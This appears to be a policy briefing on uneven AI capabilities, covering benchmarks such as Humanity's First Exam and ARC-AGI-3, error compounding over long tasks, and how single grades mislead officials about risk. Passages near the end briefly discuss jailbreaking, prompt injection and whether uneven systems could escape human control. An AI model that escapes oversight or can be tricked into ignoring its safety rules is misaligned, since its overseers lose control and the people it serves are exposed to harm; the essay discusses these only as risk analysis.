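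People do less well against the models than the exam's name suggests. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, but the best models score higher. The way questions were selected makes this gap smaller. The exam was built from questions that models got wrong, which lowers their scores, and it excluded questions that several raters got wrong, which raises the human score.

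The raters' 90.8% can't be compared with the models' 85.8%, because the models' figure requires 16 correct answers and the raters' requires only one. A person who made random mistakes at the raters' rate would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. Real people's mistakes would cluster too, so the true figure is probably a good deal higher, but without it nobody can say that the best models are less consistent than people. The models' failures are still evidence of jagged capabilities, since the same systems can prove theorems.

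### Pictures and clocks

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers on the exam to visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the visual errors included misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all errors) and miscounting objects (23%).

The models were about twice as likely to answer a question wrongly if it included a picture. Pictures therefore accounted for more of the errors than one would expect from the exam's mix of 316 picture questions and 228 text questions. Giving the models more time to reason also helped far less with pictures than with text.

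Some abilities have too few questions to support any conclusion. Basic arithmetic has only three families, and structural analogy, one of the planned skills, has none. So the exam is better evidence that vision is a weak spot than that any particular text skill is reliable.

Reading a clock with hands is a familiar example of the same weakness. ClockBench tests this with pictures of clocks. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%, according to The Decoder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best score at 50.1% and contrasts it with a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

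AI systems read clocks poorly in 2025 and early 2026, but the 50.1% figure doesn't show whether the best models still do. It predates GPT-6.2, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and it depends on how hard the clocks were. In a Chinese study from about a year before ClockBench, GPT-4o scored 54.8% on a set of clocks and gauges, although it was a weaker model than the one that scored 13.3% on ClockBench.

In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many picture problems that the best models could not solve a year earlier, but that their geometric reasoning was still on a par with young children's. One writer ran these tests, and both models have since had successors, but the results agree with those of the November exam.

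### ARC-AGI-3: a weakness that disappeared in a few months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but for the first half of 2026 the best language models could solve almost nothing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

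The example no longer applies to the best models. The table shows a selection from ARC Prize's *Results* and each model's scores on the two earlier tests in the series, which use static puzzles.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
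| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are nearly level on the first two tests and about 70 points apart on the third. Someone who knew only the older scores would have wrongly expected them to do about equally well at the games, although the general factor makes this kind of inference fairly safe on average.

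The table also shows how much results vary between models. Several smaller or cheaper models were still below 11% in the autumn, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and Grok 4.7 at about 10%. A public body that bought one of these after reading about the best models would have a very different system from the ones it read about.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Because the baseline excludes people who gave up, it is a harder standard than the average player. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to finish the games.

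The result depends heavily on how the model runs. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra's best score was 62.7%. In a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, it scored 99.9%. The model was the same in both, so the 37-point difference comes from how the software around it handles memory. If Sonnet and Inkling ran in different set-ups, that could explain some of the gap between them too. An official who wants to know what a product can do should ask for tests of the whole product, including its memory tools, and not only of the model inside it.

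ARC Prize says that passing the test doesn't make Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. But the scores show that learning an unfamiliar system by trial and error is no longer a general weakness of the best models. They also make one of the four-axis index's findings out of date. At the end of August, a few days before GPT-6 appeared, the index placed the best models only about level with skilled generalists at fluid intelligence.

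### How small errors add up over long tasks

A system that rarely makes mistakes can still be bad at long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
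| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Going from 99% to 99.9% is a small gain on an ordinary benchmark, but it lets the system handle tasks ten times as long. Two models whose scores differ by less than a point can therefore perform very differently on a long task.

Rojas warns that a model scoring 96% to 98% on Humanity's First Exam could fail most multi-step tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, its chance of completing a task does fall below half after 23 steps. But the exam's questions were chosen because models fail them, so 97% isn't a realistic success rate for the steps of an ordinary job.

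The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects them, and neither assumption is quite right. Astra's errors on the exam were clustered, so it should do better than the formula predicts on jobs that avoid its weak spots and worse on jobs full of them. Correction can make an even bigger difference. A system that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step. But an uncorrected mistake early on can mislead a system for the rest of the task.

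Researchers can study these effects with an artificial task whose steps stay equally easy as their number grows. Ordinary long jobs are less suitable because they usually get harder as they get longer, so a failure might come from either the length or the difficulty. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long execution by language models, uses such a task and compares standard models with "thinking" ones, which reason before they answer.

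The same arithmetic applies to time horizons, which mean little without a success rate. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a person ten hours, and its risk of failure is constant for each minute of human work. Its horizon would be about 3.2 hours at an 80% success rate and less than nine minutes at 99%. A headline could correctly say that this system can do ten-hour tasks, and a manager who needs 99% reliability could correctly complain that it can't be trusted with fifteen minutes of work. Real systems won't follow this pattern exactly.

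### Long tasks and paid work

The newest models finish many long tasks. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra kept track of positions, rules and plans in a compact code it made up for each game, and ARC Prize quotes notes from as late as the 708th frame of one game. This is good evidence that the best models can keep track of a task for more than a few dozen steps, at least when the rules are fixed and the software preserves their memory.

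Office software is a messier setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The newer model is clearly better, but it still missed more than a quarter of the possible score, and a clerk who fell that far short on routine computer work would need close supervision.

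The gap is easier to see when an employer judges the work. Epoch AI put together a collection of tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded AI by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In a smaller attempt in February, an AI had failed every task that one of Epoch AI's researchers gave it. He had forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Models took eight months to earn about two-thirds of the marks on the larger collection.

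Earning two-thirds of the marks on a task doesn't mean doing two-thirds of the work. If a report needs correct data, a sound argument and readable charts, a version that lacks one of them may take nearly as long to repair as to write. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the standard for an employee. The tasks came from a single research organisation, whose standards may be unusually high. Still, the result shows that a model can rank first on the general index and be far from doing an ordinary professional job acceptably.

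Hong and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems look better on benchmarks than in real work. Benchmark designers usually want to compare new models with older ones, not with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. Real work requires a model to find out what is wanted, use several tools and handle whatever is already in the files.

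Results from even a few months ago can be misleading. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that popular models had scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries. GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 arrived in September. The study covers a much wider range of industries than Epoch AI's, so running the same test on the newer models would be valuable. But a briefing shouldn't present the July score as a description of AI in December.

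An AI system's ability to run a business for months is even harder to assess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says that Ethan Mollick gave Fable 5.2 several ambitious jobs, including starting a profitable business and doing original academic research, and called the model almost AGI, or "jagged AGI". Mollick is an experienced judge of these systems, but a few days with a new model can't show whether it would still be paying suppliers and answering customers six months later.

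### Whether the old contrast still holds

The best models can learn an unfamiliar game and finish it in fewer moves than a typical person, and they complete many computer tasks that last most of an hour. The claim that AI can do olympiad mathematics but fails at simple long tasks is therefore no longer true of them in general.

The slogan that AI systems can do hard things but fail at easy ones still holds for some kinds of task. The best models make repeated mistakes on easy questions about where things are in a picture or how many there are, which would matter in any long job that depends on looking carefully. They also fall short of an employer's standard in open-ended office work, but the slogan doesn't describe that weakness, because such work isn't easy for most people. The slogan remains largely accurate for small and cheap models. Inkling 2 Small, for example, solves more than 80%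 of the difficult ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but almost none of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Whether an AI system can reliably do simple, repetitive work over thousands of steps depends on tiny differences in accuracy that most benchmarks are too small to detect. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about one mistake every two runs through an exam the size of Humanity's First Exam, as would many people. But if nothing caught its errors, the model would be more likely than not to spoil a task of 1,000 steps.

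### Measurements that would settle the size of the gaps

The most useful missing figure is the failure rate on easy tasks that nobody has chosen for their difficulty. Researchers could take a random sample of the simple requests that people make, remove private details, and give each one to the models several times. The sample would have to be large, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.15% would make less than one mistake on average in a test with 544 questions. Even 3,000 correct answers in a row would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

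The answers would also need careful checking. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in several widely used benchmarks, from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of the GSM-8K word problems. When the best models fail only a few per cent of the time, their scores on a test with 2% faulty questions don't show which failures are the models' mistakes and which come from the faulty questions.

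People should take the same test as the models under the same conditions, with each person answering all four variations of every question several times. Their consistency could then be compared with the models' figure of 85.8%. If the same people also took tests of mathematics, picture puzzles and office work, researchers could see how rare a model's combination of strengths and weaknesses is among people. The jaggedness index also requires this kind of data.

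METR's time horizons would be more informative if METR measured them separately for fields such as software, mathematics, office work and tasks with pictures, each at success rates of 50%, 80% and 99%. A system might have a horizon of a day in software and ten minutes in work that involves diagrams, or the two might be close. Horizons at the higher success rates are expensive to measure because they need many more attempts, but they are the ones that matter to someone who wants to leave a system unsupervised.

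Paid work needs a similar comparison. Employers could mix finished work from AI and staff, hide who produced it, and ask experienced managers which pieces they would accept without changes. Epoch AI's tasks show that AI can be graded by an employee's standard. Grading employees' own work the same way would show how often people meet that standard.

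## Whether the unevenness will shrink

If a system's weak abilities are catching up with its strong ones, a single grade will leave out less each year, and the dispute over grades will matter less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that AI will keep improving until 2030 but leaves open whether its present shortcomings will go away. Researchers who do take a position often disagree because they are tracking different quantities.

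### The floor, the peak and the distance between them

An AI system's weakest and strongest abilities can both improve while the gap between them grows, shrinks or stays the same. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, science questions and mathematics contests, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer tasks that depend on looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The figures are old, and METR warns that those for any single benchmark are noisy, but they illustrate the point. For example, a system might start with horizons of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for visual computer use, with both doubling every four months.

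| Time | Software | Visual computer use | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 98 minutes | 50 |
| After one year | 800 minutes | 16 minutes | 784 minutes | 50 |
| After two years | 6,400 minutes | 128 minutes | 6,272 minutes | 50 |

The length of task that AI can handle in visual computer use, its weakest area, rises 64-fold in two years, yet the gap with software grows from about an hour and a half to more than 100 hours. The ratio between the two stays the same, and visual computer use continues to reach any given task length about 23 months after software does. The weakness could therefore be correctly described as disappearing, based on the rise in task length, or as getting worse, based on the gap in hours.

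*On Jaggedness* says the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, but gives no measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that time horizons across all economically valuable tasks range over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but does not predict whether that range will widen or narrow.

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) measured the change over time. They gave six Gemini models the same nine tests, which they based on parts of a standard intelligence test but made much harder. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests, and the lowest and highest of all nine scores.

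| Gemini model | Algebra in words | Similar algebra in pictures | Spotting what is missing from a picture | Lowest of nine | Highest of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46.2 | 30.8 | 53.1 | 28.9 | 95.7 |
| 1.5 Pro | 61.5 | 28.2 | 55.1 | 28.2 | 96.7 |
| 2.5 Flash | 87.2 | 69.2 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 98.4 |
| 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 69.2 | 63.3 | 62.2 | 100 |
| 3.0 Flash | 94.9 | 92.3 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100 |
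| 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 97.4 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 100 |

From 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro, the score for spotting missing parts rose by 8 points, but verbal algebra's lead over it grew from 6 points to 26. Over the whole period, the gap between the lowest and highest scores narrowed from 67 points to 20. Some of that narrowing was unavoidable once the lowest score rose, because the highest began at 95.7% and could gain only 4.3 points. The same problem affects the fall in the jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues calculated for two Gemini models.

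Near the top of a scale, comparing error rates can give a different answer from comparing scores. Between 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, verbal algebra's lead over spotting missing parts in pictures shrank from 34 points to 18. But 2.5 Flash made errors 3.7 times as often on the pictures as on the algebra, and 3.1 Pro made them 8 times as often, so by that measure the gap more than doubled. However, 3.1 Pro got only one of the 39 algebra questions wrong, and a second mistake would have lowered its ratio to about 4, so these tests can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

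Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that visual organisation remained "largely stagnant" and that more scaling may not overcome the limits of the models' design. Their results only partly support this. The score for spotting missing parts stayed flat for three models, but then rose by more than 26 points over the next three. Scores on picture algebra started far below those on verbal algebra and ended level with them.

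### How training can leave a hole

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model small enough for readers to see where one of its weaknesses came from. The model learned the 15 puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards and had a conventional program solve each one. He wrote each solution as a string of symbols, the starting board followed by the number of each tile to move. The model learned to predict the next symbol, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word.

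He then tested it on 3,000 scrambled boards. It solved 2,996 with exactly the moves the teaching program would have made and two more by another route. It failed on the other two, which were the easiest possible cases. One board was a single move from being solved, but it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. The other was already solved, so it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong move on each board a probability of more than 97%, so its errors couldn't have been spotted by looking for low confidence.

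The cause was the choice of training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. Bhatia's format writes out only the starting board, so the almost-solved positions near the end of every solution appeared in training only as the result of a long list of moves, and almost never as a starting board.

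A person finds the almost-solved board easy because it needs one move, but the model's performance depended on whether it had trained on similar boards. The puzzle shows how a gap in ability can form, but not how many such gaps commercial models have, because they train on far more varied material. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix this gap, though a developer would first have to think of testing a model that is good at the puzzle on an almost-solved board.

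### Where the holes may be hard to fill

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner gives four reasons to expect AI to stay uneven. Toner, who works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that her view is compatible with fast and disruptive progress.

Her first reason is that some answers are much easier to check than others. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for good answers, which works best when a computer can easily tell which answers are good. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't easily check a business strategy that will take years to succeed or fail, or a plan for two children's summer holidays that has to fit around camps, reviews and friends.

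AI has still improved quickly at work of this kind. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models, released over about two years, on 615 open-ended business analysis questions. The average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 87.2% for GPT-5.4, and the stricter score for complete answers rose from 13.2% to 47.6%. Grading an analysis is easier than finding out whether a strategy worked, so this only partly answers Toner. Many hard-to-check jobs also have easy-to-check parts, as *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* points out. For instance, a program can check whether two bookings clash, though not whether children will enjoy a camp.

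Toner's second reason is that some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody can paste into a model. A programmer can give a model a whole code base as text, but one of Toner's colleagues manages research money through several awkward university websites, where the guidance is scattered and partly out of date. The colleague also has to know whom to ask for an exception, and whether to email or phone them. Toner doubts that a system built to do this job at Georgetown would be much use elsewhere.

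The third reason is that some settings contain adversaries. Scientists using AI in their own laboratory all want it to succeed, but a system on the open web or in a military operation faces people who want it to fail. They may use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the system will read. Toner accepts that models are becoming harder to trick. But attackers look for whatever weakness is left, so a better average score may do little to improve a system's performance under attack.

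Her last reason is that some work is physical, including work that looks purely mental. Robots can already mix and measure some new materials, but her husband, a chemist, builds parts, finds out why they don't quite work and builds others. Many definitions would count a senior scientist's advice to him over a video call as a remote task, but that advice would draw on decades of handling equipment.

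A more capable model won't by itself solve the lack of context and physical access. An organisation also has to write down what its staff know, grant permissions or buy machinery. These gaps could therefore outlast the ones that show up on benchmarks.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest that AI capabilities are uneven because models learn mostly from what people write and do, where some mental functions leave little trace. A published proof, for example, doesn't usually record its author noticing that an approach was failing and dropping it. Their list of such functions includes metacognition, switching strategy, lifelong learning, forming new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

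Their main example is a request for a web application with three chess positions in which the player can win in one move. They gave this request ten times to each of three models from late 2025. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, but none completed the task reliably, usually because the positions were illegal. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, kept using its failing approach even after repeated feedback, although it had loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions.

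Mineault and colleagues also find that models' success rates fall more steeply than people's as tasks get longer, and they treat this as a deficit that hasn't shrunk since GPT-4. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the time horizon at a 50% success rate grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the horizon at 80% remained about a fifth as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found roughly the same ratio. For the people who did METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is about a twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon, which means a gentler decline.

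This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer, not how high those rates are. The people had a 50% chance of finishing a 90-minute task and a 20% chance of finishing a 16-hour one, while Mythos has a 50% chance of finishing a 16-hour task. If we extend the paper's two curves, people overtake Mythos only on tasks of more than 200 hours, which both would nearly always fail.

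Researchers could also use the theory to explain any failure after the fact, by attributing it to a function missing from the data. Some of the theory's claims can be checked, and later results have weakened one of them. The August 2026 version cites the ARC-AGI tests as evidence that models struggle to adapt to unknown rules, but within weeks the best models were finishing nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games. Mineault and colleagues propose recording eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity during suitable tasks, starting with about 500 hours of data. They accept that ordinary AI research may remove the unevenness first.

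### The case that the gaps will close

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he expects training on many kinds of task to produce general ability (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). By his account, GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as roughly estimating a house's price after seeing a list of sizes and prices. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, having begun with mathematics contests and moved on to code and then to many other tasks.

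Patel (2025) had argued the opposite two months earlier in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel, and argues that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need them. Amodei replied in the interview that developers build the environments to provide enough variety for the model to generalise, not to cover every skill.

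Amodei also said that training on checkable tasks already improves performance on uncheckable ones. He was 90% confident that "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and his one fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. If that doubt proved right, AI would do all checkable tasks but only some of the others, which is the uneven outcome that Toner's first reason predicts. Amodei has a commercial interest in the optimistic answer.

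Another argument is that AI will fix its own weaknesses. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes systems that could do all the research work at an AI company that a person can do remotely. Some researchers think such systems would build better ones, and that those would build better ones still. Toner notes that people who expect this also tend to expect the remaining weaknesses to disappear, since the AI could research how to fix them. She doesn't think they are obviously wrong.

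Automated research would probably speed up repairs wherever researchers can measure success. It would help less with skills they can't measure, such as giving a minister sound advice, because an automated researcher also needs a way to tell whether a change has improved the model. The sceptics Forethought describes also expect physical processes, such as hardware development, to slow progress.

The most concrete argument that the unevenness will shrink is that many famous failures no longer occur. Toner opened with the example of models that answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but couldn't count how many times two lines crossed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting every such failure on each new model. In November, Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that "the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

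The gaps Mollick still found were in taste and judgement. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 and make it engaging. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Mollick had to point out each problem, which Fable then fixed within minutes. He wasn't sure whether the model or his own instructions were at fault, which suggests that the remaining gaps will be harder to measure than errors such as miscounted lines.

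Judging by famous failures also makes failures in general seem to be disappearing faster than they are, because developers work hardest on the ones everybody knows about. Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) describes AI companies finding the one weakness that holds up many uses and then suddenly removing it, but obscure weaknesses don't get this attention. Google DeepMind researchers looked for easy questions that the newest models get wrong and readily found enough to fill an exam.

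Mollick also describes the view of the writer Tomas Pueyo, who thinks the unevenness will stop mattering. Pueyo argues that human ability is roughly fixed while AI's is growing, so AI will eventually beat people even at the things it is relatively bad at. This could be true even if the gap between AI's weakest and strongest abilities kept growing. Toner accepts that AI may one day be better than people at most or all things, but she is concerned with the years before that, when the order in which abilities arrive determines who gains and who loses. Mollick objects to Pueyo's view because some weak abilities may not improve along with the others, such as models' inability to remember and learn permanently from new tasks.

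### Deep and contingent worlds

Much of this disagreement depends on why AI's abilities have risen together so far. Epoch AI describes two possibilities in its article on "Claudiness". In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work. They rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers fund work on all of them.

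Suppose a model scores 50% on tests of coding, law and medicine, and its successor scores 60% on all three. In a deep world, one improvement produced all the gains. In a contingent world, three teams each collected data and trained the model for their own field. After several such generations, the test scores would correlate strongly in either world, so we can't tell from a large general factor which one we are in. We could tell if the company closed its law team, because law scores would then keep rising in a deep world but stall in a contingent one.

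AI's history includes both narrow and broad gains. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, while early large language models trained on general web text overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI counts Claude's pattern of scores as slight evidence that gains in one area don't automatically carry over to others, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Krakauer's finding of a shrinking general factor would support the same view, but it rests on too few models.

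Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they can't have practised, and checking whether the scores follow general capability. In a deep world, they should. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which could make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

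A more direct method is to train a model on one kind of task and see what else improves. Three experiments from 2026 did this and got mixed results.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks. The model's scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. On a benchmark of software projects that take hours, it finished five of 20 after training, up from one, although it had never trained on tasks that long. The paper concludes that the model had gained little new knowledge but had learned a way of finishing work. This is the result we would expect in a deep world, at least for the kinds of computer task that the benchmarks cover.

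*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared training in mathematics, code, general reasoning and SQL, a language for querying databases. It calculated the accuracy that each kind of training could guarantee in the other fields. Mathematics training raised the guaranteed accuracy in every other field, by as much as 25.9 points in general reasoning. SQL training lowered it by 4 points in mathematics, and SQL remained the most isolated field. Whether the unevenness shrinks may therefore depend on which skill a developer trains first.

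*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) is relevant to the dispute between Toner and Amodei. It compared two sources of reward: a program that checks whether an answer is correct, and a reward model, which is a second AI model that scores answers by quality. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics itself. Training with the checking program, however, soon stopped improving open-ended answers, whatever questions the model practised on. Developers can therefore train for tasks that no program can check, but the results will depend on how well the reward model scores answers. The experiment used small models and single replies, so the largest systems may behave differently.

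These results fit a world between the two extremes, in which training on one skill also improves others, but helps less when they are less closely related. Epoch AI thinks developers could keep every benchmark rising even in a contingent world, as long as they have enough money, computing power and suitable data. Skills with few paying customers would then lag. Handling a government department's own forms, exceptions and local rules is a likely example, and these details are also hard to put into text, as Toner's colleague found. A department could run its own version of Epoch AI's test by keeping a set of such tasks private from developers and giving them to each new model. If scores on these tasks rose in step with the general index, that would be good evidence that the gaps close without anyone paying to close them.

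## Whether a single grade leads officials to overrate or underrate risk

As long as AI systems have uneven abilities, officials will keep reading grades that leave out the gaps. Some researchers worry that a modest grade will hide one dangerous skill, and others that a high grade will make a system look more capable than it is. A single grade can cause both errors for the same system, although people tend to treat them as rival predictions.

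### How one grade causes both errors

System U, from the comparison of grading rules, scores 95 on three abilities and 15 on a fourth. Suppose an official sees one number for U and assumes every ability is close to it, which would be a reasonable guess about a person.

| Number the official sees | Guess for the three strong abilities | Guess for the weak ability |
|---|---|---|
| Average (75) | 20 points too low | 60 points too high |
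| Minimum (15) | 80 points too low | Correct |
| Maximum (95) | Correct | 80 points too high |

If the grade is the average, the three underestimates and the one overestimate cancel out exactly, so the official's estimate of U is right overall even though it is wrong for every ability.

Overrating an ability is also different from overrating a risk. A system can cause harm through what it does well, such as helping a criminal break into computers, or through what it does badly, such as misreading scans for a hospital that trusts it. An official who overestimates a system will worry too much about the first kind of harm and too little about the second, and an official who underestimates it will do the opposite.

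An AI system can get much better at a dangerous skill without its overall grade changing much. As Epoch AI explains, a cyberattacker has to find a weakness in some software and then design an exploit, a way to use that weakness. A system that finds a weakness in 90% of programs but can exploit only 10% of the weaknesses it finds would succeed in 9% of its attacks. If its successor could exploit 60%, it would succeed in 54%, six times as often. But if designing exploits is one of 20 equally weighted abilities and the others stay the same, the average score rises by only 2.5 points, which might not change a grade on a scale from 1 to 5.

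Even without a grade, a famous silly mistake can lead an official to underrate an AI system's risk. Almost anyone who can break into an operating system can also count the letters in a word, so a report that a chatbot miscounted some letters looks like good evidence that the chatbot can't do anything dangerous.

High grades can mislead officials in two ways. An official may read one as a sign of all-round competence. Morris and colleagues think users who have seen what a system does best may overestimate how well it does its weakest tasks, and then trust it with work it does badly. An official may also take a high test score as proof of practical ability. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks are a flawed way to predict when AI will do people's jobs, and uses GDPval as its example, although hundreds of experts helped to make that test realistic. The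 same caution should apply to tests of dangerous knowledge, because planning and carrying out an attack also involves practical work, such as obtaining equipment and overcoming setbacks.

### Great skill without common sense

Morris and colleagues argue that unevenness itself could make a system either more or less dangerous. They describe a "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish folklore that obeys orders too literally. A system with superhuman ability in coding or science but little awareness of context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, which they think could raise the risk of accidents and misuse.

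On the other hand, a very uneven system may be too specialized to carry out a complicated plan by itself. It would need people to supply the skills it lacks, and those people could notice what it was doing. Morris and colleagues think such a system arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than one that is good at everything. They offer no measurements to support either argument and leave the question to later research.

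The two arguments are compatible because they concern different harms. A missing ability protects against a system that acts alone, but it protects against a human attacker using the system only if the attacker lacks that ability too. On a job that needs all four abilities, U rarely succeeded alone but usually succeeded once a person took over the fourth task. The same applies whether the work is criminal or legitimate. To judge whether a weakness makes a system safe, an official therefore has to consider who will use it.

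Risk also depends on how a model's strengths and weaknesses combine. Morris and colleagues contrast a model that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts with one that is good at cyberattacks but easy to jailbreak, meaning that users can trick it into ignoring its safety rules. An average can give a model like the second a lower grade than a safer model. Suppose two models both score 90 for cyberattacks, but one scores 20 for resisting jailbreaks and the other scores 90. Their averages are 55 and 90, so an official who treats a low grade as a sign of low risk would worry more about the model that is harder to jailbreak.

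Morris and colleagues also suggest that improvement in a system's weakest abilities can be an early sign of new strengths. Planning an attack with a biological weapon, for instance, takes both reasoning and knowledge of the field, and a system whose general abilities have all improved has more of what a dangerous skill requires. They think systems whose weakest abilities are very poor are unlikely to have much effect on society, however good they are at a few things, because almost any task requires a minimum of memory or planning.

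This is plausible for skills that depend on many others, but a grade based on the weakest ability can still come too late, as Coey argued. Morris and colleagues accept that anyone who tracks only a system's weakest abilities could be surprised by a strong one. Their example, from January 2026, was a sudden jump in AI's ability to find software flaws, which could threaten power grids or banks before anyone had improved their defences. Ten weeks later, Anthropic announced a model that raised this concern.

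### When the work differs from the test

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans explains more precisely how an average misleads. He compares the tasks in a public benchmark with the tasks an organisation has, and shows that a system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation relies most on the tasks the system does worst.

A simple version needs only error rates and shares of work:

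error rate in use − error rate on the benchmark = Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ) × eᵢ

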